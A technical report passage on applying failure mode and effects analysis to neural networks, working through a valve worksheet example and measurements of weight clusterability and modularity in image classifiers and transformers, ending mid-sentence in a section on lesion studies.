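# Neural network modules as components for failure mode and effects analysis

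## What failure mode and effects analysis needs from a component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, during a product's design, how each of its parts could fail and what would happen if it did. An analyst lists the parts, states what each one is meant to do, writes down the ways it could stop doing it, and traces the consequences up to the whole system. The formal method dates from the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to need it, according to the Society of Automotive Engineers guide *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001). The US military issued its own procedure in 1974, and Ford applied the method to manufacturing as well as design in 1988.

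Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a parts list. A trained neural network, the kind of program that recognises images or writes text, has no list that pairs each part with a purpose. Researchers have found or built candidate parts inside networks. Judging these candidates requires knowing what an analyst needs from a part before writing a worksheet row for it, which is easiest to see with a valve.

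### One row for a shutdown valve

*Failures and failure analysis*, a set of notes summarising a chapter of Marvin Rausand's textbook *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, uses the example of a valve on a pipeline that feeds gas to a production plant. In an emergency, a signal makes the control system release the hydraulic pressure in the valve, which should then close and stop the gas. The row below describes the valve using the columns of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the revised military standard. The function, failure mode and causes come from the notes, and the other entries are illustrative.

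| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | 3.2.1 |
| Item | Hydraulic fail-safe gate valve on the gas feed |
| Function | On an emergency signal, close and stop the gas flow within 10 seconds |
| Failure mode | Fails to close on command |
| Causes | Broken spring; blocked hydraulic return line; too much friction at the stem or gate; sand or debris in the valve |
| Operating mode | Normal production, valve open, emergency signal arrives |
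| Local effect | Valve stays open |
| Next higher effect | Shutdown system cannot cut off the gas |
| End effect | Gas keeps flowing into the emergency; possible explosion |
| Detection | None while the valve stands open; a test closure reveals the fault |
| Compensating provisions | Second valve upstream; operator closes a manual valve |
| Severity | Category I, catastrophic |
| Remarks | Test more often if the gas carries sand |

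The identification number ties the row to a block on the system diagram, so anyone can get from the worksheet to the drawing and back. The item column names that block. The analysis depends most on the function column. The Department of Defense wanted this column to cover both what the part does and how it relates to the parts it connects to, as in "stop the gas within 10 seconds of the signal."

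A failure mode is how a component fails, as seen from outside, and is easily confused with the cause. If a valve does not close when signaled because its spring is broken, not closing is the failure mode and the broken spring is the cause. The distinction depends on the level of analysis, since the broken spring would itself be a failure mode on a worksheet for the valve's internal parts.

The operating mode column records when the failure happens. SAE gives the example of a landing gear fault, which does no harm in cruise but may do a great deal during landing. The next three columns describe the effects on the valve, the shutdown system one level up, and the plant. The analyst fills these in assuming this is the only failure in the plant, but if nobody could notice the failure, the analyst must also consider a second failure on top of it. A valve stuck open looks like one that is open in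 normal service, so no one learns of the fault until a test or an emergency. The detection column therefore deserves as much attention as the effects columns. Compensating provisions are whatever limits the damage. Severity grades the worst potential outcome on a four-step scale, from an unscheduled repair up to death or the loss of the system. The remarks column holds anything else.

Analysts with failure data can also calculate a criticality number for the row. The extended method, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, uses the formula $C_m = \beta \alpha \lambda_p t$, where $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate, $\alpha$ is the fraction of its failures that occur in this mode, $\beta$ is the probability that a failure in this mode does the stated degree of harm, and $t$ is the operating time. If the list includes all of a part's failure modes, their $\alpha$ values add up to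 one.

### Where the failure modes come from

Once the function is written down, the failure modes follow almost mechanically. The car industry's current FMEA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) start from this list in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*. For the valve, no function means that it does not close, partial means that it closes but leaks, delayed means that it takes 40 seconds to close, and unintended means that it closes without a signal and stops production needlessly. Campean and colleagues also repeat a rule of thumb from practice that failure modes come in the same unit as the function, here seconds for the closing time and flow for the leak.

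The list of failure modes changes if the function changes. Without the ten-second limit, slow closing would no longer be a failure. If the valve also had to reopen afterwards, "fails to open" would be added to the list. For common equipment, analysts don't have to derive the list themselves. The trade magazine Valve World Americas reprints a standard table of valve failure modes from ISO 14224, with codes for failures such as failing to close on demand and operating without demand. Such tables are possible because a great many valves serve the same few functions.

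The stated function also determines what does *not* count as a failure. *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes*, Idaho National Laboratory's guidance for classifying failures at US nuclear plants, says not to record a failure when a circuit breaker trips because of excess current elsewhere in the system. The breaker is meant to trip in that case. If a fault inside the breaker causes the same trip, the analyst records it as a failure. The analyst has to know the breaker's purpose to distinguish the two cases.

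### Hardware, functional and process analyses

A hardware FMEA starts with the physical items identified in the drawings, usually small ones, and works upward. A functional FMEA starts with what the system has to deliver and treats each block as a black box. The Department of Defense reserved functional FMEA for systems whose items the analyst cannot identify individually, or that are complex enough to need top-down analysis. In a process FMEA, the items are the steps people take to make the product. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies process FMEA to an eleven-step machine-learning pipeline. This may well catch a bad training set, but it does not identify parts inside the finished network.

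Software has always been a poor fit for FMEA. The 1980 military standard excluded it. SAE included it and listed four failure modes of particular interest for a software element: it does not run, it runs incompletely, it runs at the wrong time, or it produces a wrong result. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry association VDA, describes the latest FMEA as methodologically limited for software risks and counts AI models among the software that needs analysis. According to VDA, any such analysis requires that someone has already allocated the software's functions to elements of an architecture, which nobody has done for the inside of an ordinary trained network.

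### Four tests for a component boundary

The worksheet columns suggest four tests for whether a proposed part of a network qualifies as a component. These tests are this report's interpretation of the columns and do not appear as a list in any standard.

A component has to be separable, because an analyst who fails one item at a time assumes that the item can fail while everything else stays as it was. SAE defines a module as a self-contained unit that performs a specific task or class of tasks. Such a unit can still depend on things outside it, and engineers have some freedom in where they draw its boundary, as long as they can say what is inside and consider the failure of that alone. For example, INL puts a battery charger's input and output breakers inside the charger's boundary and leaves the load breakers in the distribution panels outside. Room cooling falls outside every component's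 boundary, although equipment may fail without it after a while.

The analysis also needs a statement of the part's function that is definite enough for the part to violate. SAE defines a failure as the inability to perform a *required* function within *previously specified* limits, and both phrases are hard to apply to a trained network. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts a conventional component, which has a written functional specification, with a learned one, whose specification is a set of training examples that can never cover every possible input. A part inside the network usually has even less of a specification, because the examples normally specify only the output of the whole network. A researcher can observe the part and infer a role for it, but that role is a description of its behavior rather than a requirement. If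 the part later does something else, the description may have been wrong and the part may not have failed.

The component's function must also stay the same across inputs and versions. A landing gear fault has different effects in cruise and on landing, but the landing gear has the same job on every flight. A network part that handled dates in one text and French verbs in the next would need a new row for each. SAE holds that the final analysis must reflect the product as installed in the field, and that each design change calls for a check on whether the analysis needs an update. Developers retrain networks often, and a row about a part that the next version no longer contains is of little use.

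Finally, an analyst has to be able to trace effects across an interface, from the part to its neighbours and on to the system. FMEA is weak at this even for ordinary machinery. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, compared it with two other methods and found that it cannot follow failures that travel outside the intended connections. In their example, engineers designed power substations to run independently, but when one shuts down, its load shifts to its neighbours, which overload in turn. With a neural network, the difficulty is instead that there are so many intended connections that almost any part can affect almost any later one.

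### Neurons and layers as candidate parts

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons that operate in parallel form a *layer*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Training* sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in the final output, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In ordinary training, no one assigns a function to any individual neuron.

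Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer breaks text into fragments called tokens and alternates two kinds of layer, one that moves information between tokens and one that processes each token separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers read. Researchers find out what a part contributes by *ablation*, which means switching the part off, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what the network gets worse at.

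Neurons and layers have exact boundaries and addresses, so they are easy to enter as items in the first two columns of the worksheet. The third column, function, is harder to fill in. If the function of neuron 2,071 in layer 14 is to compute the formula above, the neuron never fails, because it computes its sum correctly even when the network mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. (A faulty chip could corrupt the sum, but that would be a failure of the chip.) The function could instead be described by a meaning, such as "detects wheels", but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and a large model can have millions of neurons.

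While a neuron is too small to be a useful component, a layer is too big because it takes part in nearly everything the network does. Its row in the analysis would record only that the network fails when the layer fails, which is true but unhelpful.

### The argument for a single failure mode

Failure analysis may not need to consider what is inside a learned component. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how replacing programmed code with machine learning affects the safety standard for road vehicles. They accepted that learned components have their own kinds of faults, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argued that these faults can only raise the error rate, which leads to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take that form, so they concluded that the failure analysis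 of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply.

Much of this applies to neural networks. Of the four software failure modes from SAE, only a wrong result can come from a plain network itself. The network goes through the same sequence of operations for every input, so if it does not run, stops halfway or runs at the wrong moment, the fault lies in the surrounding software or hardware. Campean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they adapt the seven-way list to systems with embedded AI. Where the output is a category, such as a type of traffic sign, they see no use for "degraded" or "exceeding", because a degraded category is a wrong one.

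Still, "incorrect output" covers failures with very different consequences. A network whose function is to report pedestrians can miss one who is there, which may kill someone, or report one who is not, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. An analyst would want a separate row and severity for each. Timing matters as well, and Campean and colleagues keep "delayed" on their list and add "early". Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), one of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, make finer distinctions in *STEAM & MoSAFE* by sorting *sequences* of errors into patterns. Missing a pedestrian in a single camera frame is a different problem from missing her in fifty consecutive frames. With only one failure mode, $\alpha$ in the criticality formula is always one because there are no other modes to apportion failures to.

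But all of these distinctions come from stating the network's external function more carefully, which doesn't require looking inside it. Salay and colleagues made a separate argument about the inside, and it bears more directly on modules. They considered end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands with no separate lane detection or path planning. They held that such a system no longer has a unit that a team could develop independently of the architecture. Someone might extract units with distinct functions from the trained network, but that structure emerged in training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. They also did not think the layers could serve as an architecture, since the layers are more of a generic execution layer on which training implements the actual functionality. They recommended that the standard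 allow machine learning only inside the components of a programmed architecture.

In the terms used above, they thought the parts of a network would fail the stability test. They gave no measurements to support this claim, but experiments can check it.

### What finer boundaries would add

Without internal boundaries, the steering network's failure mode is "wrong steering command for some input", the local effect is that same wrong command, and there is no place between cause and consequence to put a monitor. If the network contained a part that located lane markings and passed all four tests, the failure mode could be "reports a lane where there is none" and the next higher effect could be a bad path. A monitor could then compare the reported lane with a map before the car turned.

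The Department of Defense standard has a procedure for this kind of nesting. If a block on the diagram is a replaceable module, the analyst performs a separate FMEA on its internal functions, as though the module were a whole system. The failures that appear at the module's inputs and outputs then become its failure modes one level up. A neural network is very easy to replace, but it lacks the list of internal functions that this procedure needs.

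Analyzing a component's parts can also reveal failure modes that the functional analysis missed. SAE gives the example of a filter that keeps electrical interference out of a device. The functional analysis lists two failure modes for the filter, no filtering and no output. A shorted resistor, a shorted inductor and an open capacitor all result in no filtering, so they add nothing new. But a shorted capacitor shorts the output, which the analyst then has to add to the list.

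SAE warns that software FMEAs are labour-intensive and advises analysts to limit them, in most cases, to the elements on which safety or something equally important depends. Good partitioning between critical and non-critical elements reduces the work. Without boundaries inside a neural network, an analyst cannot separate the two and must treat the whole network as critical if any one of its outputs is.

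## Measurements of clusters in the weights of trained networks

The weights of a trained network specify how strongly its neurons are connected, so one way to look for parts is to search the weights for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. The search requires no input data and no assumptions about what any part is for. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied it to image classifiers, from small laboratory networks to large published ones. The paper replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same method with different settings.

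### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Filan and colleagues started with fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron, input pixel and final output becomes a point. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. A weight of −0.9 therefore counts the same as a weight of 0.9, although the two have opposite effects on the next neuron. The graph does not include the constant $b$ in each neuron's formula.

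Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a *channel*, a map of where its pattern occurs. In the graph of a convolutional network, the points are channels, and the strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the part of the filter that connects them. Filan and colleagues left the input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

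### Scoring a division with n-cut

The *degree* of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the *volume* of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For a division of the network into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that run from group $X_i$ to the rest of the network. A low n-cut means that little weight crosses between groups.

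Take neurons a and b in one layer and c and d in the next. The weights a–c and b–d are 0.9, and the weights a–d and b–c are 0.1. Every neuron then has degree 1.0, and any pair of neurons has volume 2.0. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, only the two weak edges cross, with a combined strength of 0.2. Each group contributes 0.2/2.0 = 0.1, and the n-cut is 0.2. Other divisions do worse:

| Groups | Weight that crosses | N-cut |
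|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last row treats the two layers as the modules, which is the worst choice here because edges run only between layers. Dividing by volume makes the algorithm less likely to make a single neuron its own module. Such a module always adds a full 1 to the total because all of the neuron's weight is on edges that leave the module.

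The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, which gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. In the best division above, that average is 10%.

### Finding the best division

Four neurons have few enough divisions to check by hand, but the small networks in the study have about 1,800 points each, counting pixels and outputs. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in general, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which solves an easier version of the problem.

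The easier version gives each neuron a number instead of a group label, and penalizes any strong edge whose two ends get different numbers. The penalty is the sum of $A_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all edges, where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the numbers at its ends. Standard linear algebra finds the assignments with the lowest penalties, relative to the neurons' degrees. The procedure is as follows:

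1. Write the edge strengths in a table $A$ and the degrees along the diagonal of a table $D$, and compute the normalized Laplacian $L = D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch.)
3. Use each neuron's entries in those $k$ lists as its coordinates, so that every neuron becomes a position in space.
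4. Group the positions with k-means, which places $k$ centers, assigns each position to its nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats.

For the four-neuron network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Its eigenvector assigns every neuron the same number, so it cannot separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, with eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) for a, b, c and d. This places a and c at one position and b and d at another, so k-means returns the best division from the table.

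The analyst chooses $k$, the number of groups. The 2020 version used 4 groups and the 2021 paper used 12, so their n-cuts are on different scales. K-means starts from random positions, so two runs on the same network can give somewhat different groups.

### Why the comparison with shuffled networks matters

The four weights could have produced an n-cut of 0.2 by chance, without training having organized the four neurons into two pairs. There are six distinct ways to place two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1. In two of them, the strong weights connect separate pairs of neurons, and the best n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, both strong weights meet at one neuron, and no division into two groups has an n-cut below about 1.05. A random arrangement therefore has a one-in-three chance of clustering exactly as well as the trained one.

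This kind of luck quickly becomes rarer as networks grow. With three neurons per layer, three strong weights and three groups, only 6 of 84 arrangements do as well as the best. The effect of uneven weights persists in larger networks. If a layer has a few large weights and many tiny ones, it will have places where a cut removes little total weight, wherever the large ones are.

Filan and colleagues therefore measured clusterability in two ways. *Absolute clusterability* is the n-cut itself, where lower means more clusterable. *Relative clusterability* compares the network's n-cut with those of copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. For most networks, they made 50 shuffled copies, clustered each one afresh, and counted how many had an n-cut as low as the original's or lower. If none did, the p-value is about 0.02.

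For a worksheet, the absolute figure is the more direct measure of separability, because it describes how much connection weight an analyst would have to cut. The relative figure can show that training arranged the weights in groups, even if those groups are heavily interconnected.

### Results for small fully connected networks

The basic test network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Filan and colleagues trained it to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some runs used *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. They measured each network before and after *pruning*, which removed 90% of the weights. The table gives the averages for digits and some results for convolutional networks. All the results are for networks divided into 12 groups, and the column for weight that crosses between groups gives the n-cut divided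 by 12.

| Network | N-cut | Weight that crosses | N-cut when shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 84% | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, dropout | 9.97 | 83% | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 74% | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 70% | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.69 | 89% | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
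| Same, pruned | 10.46 | 87% | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 68% | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 53% | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the fully connected networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so training lowered the score in all four conditions. Pruning lowered it much further, from 10.02 to 8.88, but the shuffled copies fell almost as far, from 10.17 to 9.18. Most of the drop from pruning therefore comes from having fewer weights, and only a small part from which weights remain. Dropout increased relative clusterability more than pruning did. This is a little surprising because, according to the 2020 version, dropout should push neurons to spread their weight over many inputs, since any one input might be dropped.

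The 2020 version also reports results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which were shrunk and converted to grayscale. Without dropout, only 1 of 10 pruned networks was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and 5 were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, 9 of 10 were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. These networks classified only about 42% of the test photographs correctly, so they may not be representative of accurate networks.

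Two control experiments help narrow down what makes trained networks clusterable. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, too many to memorize, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images and no dropout, the networks memorized the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning something, even something useless, and not from weight updates alone. A second control shuffled only the nonzero weights, preserving the pattern of connections left by pruning. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these copies, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter as well as their positions.

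### Results for convolutional networks

The small convolutional networks mostly failed the relative test. All five runs beat their shuffles on both datasets only when the networks were trained without pruning and with an L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights.

VGG is a family of much deeper convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained a 16-layer version on CIFAR-10 under ten combinations of penalties, dropout and pruning. In eight of the ten, at most one run in five had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. The two exceptions combined dropout with pruning, and the researchers note that pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard practice. With no dropout or penalty, the shuffled copies had n-cuts less than half those of the trained networks. A plausible reason is that these networks have a few very large weights, and scattering them at random leaves small groups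 of neurons so weakly connected to the rest that the algorithm can separate them with a low n-cut.

The most favorable results came from six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Filan and colleagues compared each with 100 shuffled copies. Five networks beat all of them, and the sixth, Inception-V3, beat 99. But the margins were small:

| ImageNet network | N-cut | N-cut when shuffled |
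|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, with about 24% of weight crossing between clusters. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which was designed with parallel branches. Its shuffled copies score nearly the same, so the arrangement of the learned weights adds almost nothing, and one can infer very little about what the network learned from its high absolute clusterability.

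### Tasks designed to produce clusters

If clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things, a task with two independent halves should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this with pairs of images squeezed side by side into one picture. In the "same" version, both images belonged to one class, and the network had to identify it. In the "different" version, the images came from random classes, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could do well on the "different" version by processing each image separately and combining the results at the end.

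The prediction held for digits. After pruning, networks trained on the "different" task averaged an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies, while those trained on the "same" task averaged 8.92 against 9.04. For clothing, the difference was slight, and the absolute n-cuts were the opposite of what was predicted, at 8.64 for "different" and 8.45 for "same". The n-cuts also do not measure whether any cluster handled the left-hand image, which would take a lesion experiment to test.

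A related prediction failed. The researchers mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected separate regions to handle the two kinds of picture, and the n-cut to be lower than for either dataset alone, but it was between the two. They gave this result little weight because the line pictures were so artificial.

### When a low n-cut means little

Networks trained with an L2 penalty sometimes had n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. An n-cut this low nominally indicates nearly perfect modularity, but these clusterings were extremely lopsided. If eleven of the twelve groups are tiny and disconnected, and the twelfth contains everything else, no weight crosses a boundary and the n-cut is zero, even though the part of the network that computes the output is still undivided. Filan and colleagues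 retrained these networks until the n-cut rose well above zero, which seems reasonable but means that their averages for L2 leave out the degenerate runs.

The choice of how many groups to divide a network into can also give misleading results. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, the pruned fully connected networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions about as reliably as with 12, but with 2 groups none of them were. This is probably because the best way to split a deep network in two is between layers, separating early layers from late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer leaves the total weight in that layer unchanged, so this split scores the same in a trained network as in a shuffled one.

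The most awkward problem is that two networks can compute the same function and have different n-cuts. Most of these networks use neurons that output zero for a negative sum and pass a positive sum through unchanged. Dividing such a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. But it weakens the graph's edges into the neuron and strengthens the edges out of it, so spectral clustering may well move the neuron to another group. The boundary of a worksheet item would then depend on something that has no effect on behavior, which is uncomfortable. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clusterable, they normalized the weights to prevent such rescaling from affecting the n-cut.

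### A less favorable measurement

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, wanted modules that a researcher could study in isolation, and measured how close ordinary training comes to producing them. Their clusterability measure $C$ applies to the weights between two layers, after a clustering algorithm has sorted the neurons of both layers into $k$ modules:

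$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same module}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

$C$ is the fraction of squared weight that stays inside modules, so higher is better and 1 means complete separation. Squaring makes large weights count for more. In the four-neuron example, the best division keeps 90% of the weight inside modules but about 99% of the squared weight (1.62/1.64).

Golechha and colleagues used a version of spectral clustering adapted to a single pair of layers. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they found a $C$ of 0.6 with two modules, where random weights would give 0.5. It fell further as they asked for more modules. They described the clusters as highly enmeshed. The small language model Pythia-70m did no better:

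| Modules | $C$ expected by chance | $C$ measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

With four, six or eight modules, the language model scored slightly below chance. However, the chance level of $1/k$ assumes modules of equal size. If the algorithm sorted both layers into groups of 72% and 28%, random weights would also give a $C$ of about 0.6, so the result for two modules may not be above chance. The scores may also be too low, because the published algorithm groups the input and output neurons separately and lists no step that matches each input group to its best output group. Without such a step, the scores would be lower than the best available division would give. Comparing each layer with shuffled copies, as Filan and colleagues did, would help correct for unequal module sizes, but not for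 a missing matching step.

### Above chance and still not separable

The two papers' measurements agree fairly well, but the papers draw opposite conclusions from them. Filan and colleagues took their results as grounds for hope that networks are modular in some sense. Golechha and colleagues stated without qualification, in the heading of their section on ordinary training, that such networks are not modular.

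In the most clusterable of the small fully connected networks in the table, 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight leads outside the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The difference is reliable, since every trained network was more clusterable than every shuffle, but an analyst cannot treat a cluster with 70% of its weight on outside connections as a self-contained module. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* likewise describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense."

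Clustering in the ImageNet networks can be statistically detectable but too weak to be useful. The n-cut of ResNet-34 is dozens of standard deviations below the average of its shuffled copies, because the shuffles of such a large network are nearly identical. In the trained network, 52.7% of the weight crosses between clusters, compared with 53.1% in the shuffled copies.

A component can have a strong outside connection and still be suitable for the analysis. The shutdown valve from the worksheet sits on a pipe that carries all of the plant's gas, but it has only a few connections, and the engineer knows what passes through each. A cluster with hundreds of neurons has thousands of outside connections of unknown meaning, so an analyst who makes the cluster fail has no short list of places to look for the next higher effect.

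Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that dividing a network by its structure gives limited guarantees about how the pieces will behave. A divided network can match the original's accuracy on test data and still disagree with it on borderline inputs, where a small change flips the answer. The researchers proposed requiring agreement near those borderlines, and then built divisions by learning which parts to keep. Language classifiers mostly met the requirement, while image classifiers often did not. This method differs from weight clustering, but if the finding generalizes, the image networks that dominate the clusterability results may be harder to divide without changing their behavior.

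### Weight graphs of language models

Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Most recent work on modules in large language models starts from the models' behavior on text. For example, *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that are active on the same samples. Transformers are also harder to draw as a graph, because each layer adds its output to a shared running total that later layers take as input, so no single weight connects a part in layer 2 to a part in layer 9.

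Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gets around this by comparing directions. The running total is a list of $d$ numbers for each token, and each component writes along certain directions in that $d$-dimensional space and reads along others. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes and $R$ the matrix through which a later one reads, their coupling is

$$\frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

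where the bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. The coupling is zero when the reader ignores everything the writer produces. For randomly oriented components, its square averages exactly $1/d$, so each pair has a known chance level. Wang computed these scores for seven models, from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, up to Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion.

Much of the analysis concerns attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. In untrained models, the couplings between heads were at chance level. After training, 70% to 89% of head pairs in each model differed from chance by more than two standard deviations. Some of these pairs were unusually strongly connected and others unusually weakly connected, so the wiring of a language model clearly has a lot of learned structure.

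It is less clear that the structure separates into modules. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs were coupled significantly above chance, so a graph of all these pairs would be very dense. Wang therefore kept only the exceptional pairs, 1,051 out of 28,512 candidates, before looking for groups. An algorithm then found five communities of 19 to 38 heads each, and switching off one of these communities destroyed most of the model's ability to copy from earlier in a text. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so none corresponds to a single layer or a short run of layers.

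Wang's division has a *modularity* of 0.283. Modularity is the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected if edges joined heads at random, with each head keeping its total edge weight. A score of zero means the division is no better than random, but random graphs can also score well above zero because the algorithm searches for the highest-scoring division. Wang computed this score after removing more than 96% of the candidate connections. An analyst who wanted to isolate a community would also have to deal with the weaker connections that Wang removed.

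Neurons also show real structure but poor separation. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of neurons in which one could feed the other. Wang counted 140,927 pairs with a coupling of 0.2 or more, about ten thousand times the 14 or so expected by chance. Those are only about one pair in 4,400, and most pairs were coupled no more strongly than chance would predict.

The map shows which components could communicate, and Wang states that it does not show which ones do on any given input. The map also depends on how one defines an edge. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) diagrammed the strongest links between heads in GPT-2 small using several formulas. With the composition score, which Wang's coupling generalizes, many of the strongest links ran between early and late layers. With their own measure, fewer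 early heads appeared, and heads with known roles in naming people appeared more often.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model based partly on the brain, and reports that a graph with positive modularity emerges in the model's weight matrices during training. Discarding the weaker connections left a dense core with a sparser periphery. The paper describes this as consistent with modular structure, but it is not obvious that an analyst could divide a dense core into components.

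### Modules that a graph of neurons would miss

All of these weight graphs except Wang's and Yamagiwa's use individual neurons or channels as nodes, which assumes that a module is a set of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) challenges this assumption. Two functions can occupy separate directions in a layer's activity while every neuron contributes to both.

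For example, suppose the input to a version of the four-neuron network contains two unrelated quantities, $x$ and $y$. Neuron a carries $x + y$ and neuron b carries $x - y$. In the next layer, c computes $0.5a + 0.5b$, which is $x$, and d computes $0.5a - 0.5b$, which is $y$. (This ignores the fixed function that each neuron applies to its sum.) All four weights have an absolute value of 0.5, so the divisions {a, c}, {b, d} and {a, d}, {b, c} both have an n-cut of 1.0, and the graph has no clusters. Yet $x$ and $y$ never interfere with each other, and a researcher who looked along the directions $x$ and $y$ instead of at the neurons would find two separate channels.

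A high n-cut is therefore weak evidence against modules in general, though it is still good evidence against modules made of whole neurons. Directions are also harder than neurons to enter on an FMEA worksheet. An analyst can identify a neuron by its index and switch it off, but a direction is defined only for a particular set of weights, so someone has to find it again whenever those weights change.

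## Lesion and activation studies of what clusters do

Clustering a network's weights shows which neurons connect strongly to each other. To fill in the function column of a worksheet, an analyst also needs to know what each group does, and a well-separated group may have no particular function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that even groups built into the architecture do not necessarily take on meaningful roles.

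### Separate wiring without a separate job

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this on a network with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd, both even or mixed. The only information each half needed from the other was therefore whether its digit was odd or even. They controlled how separate the halves were by varying the number of connections between them, from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

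They measured in three ways whether each half specialized in its own digit. They retrained only the last few weights to see how well a half could name each digit, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognized one digit and counted how many were in each half, and they checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other digit changed. Each measurement $M$ gives a specialization score of

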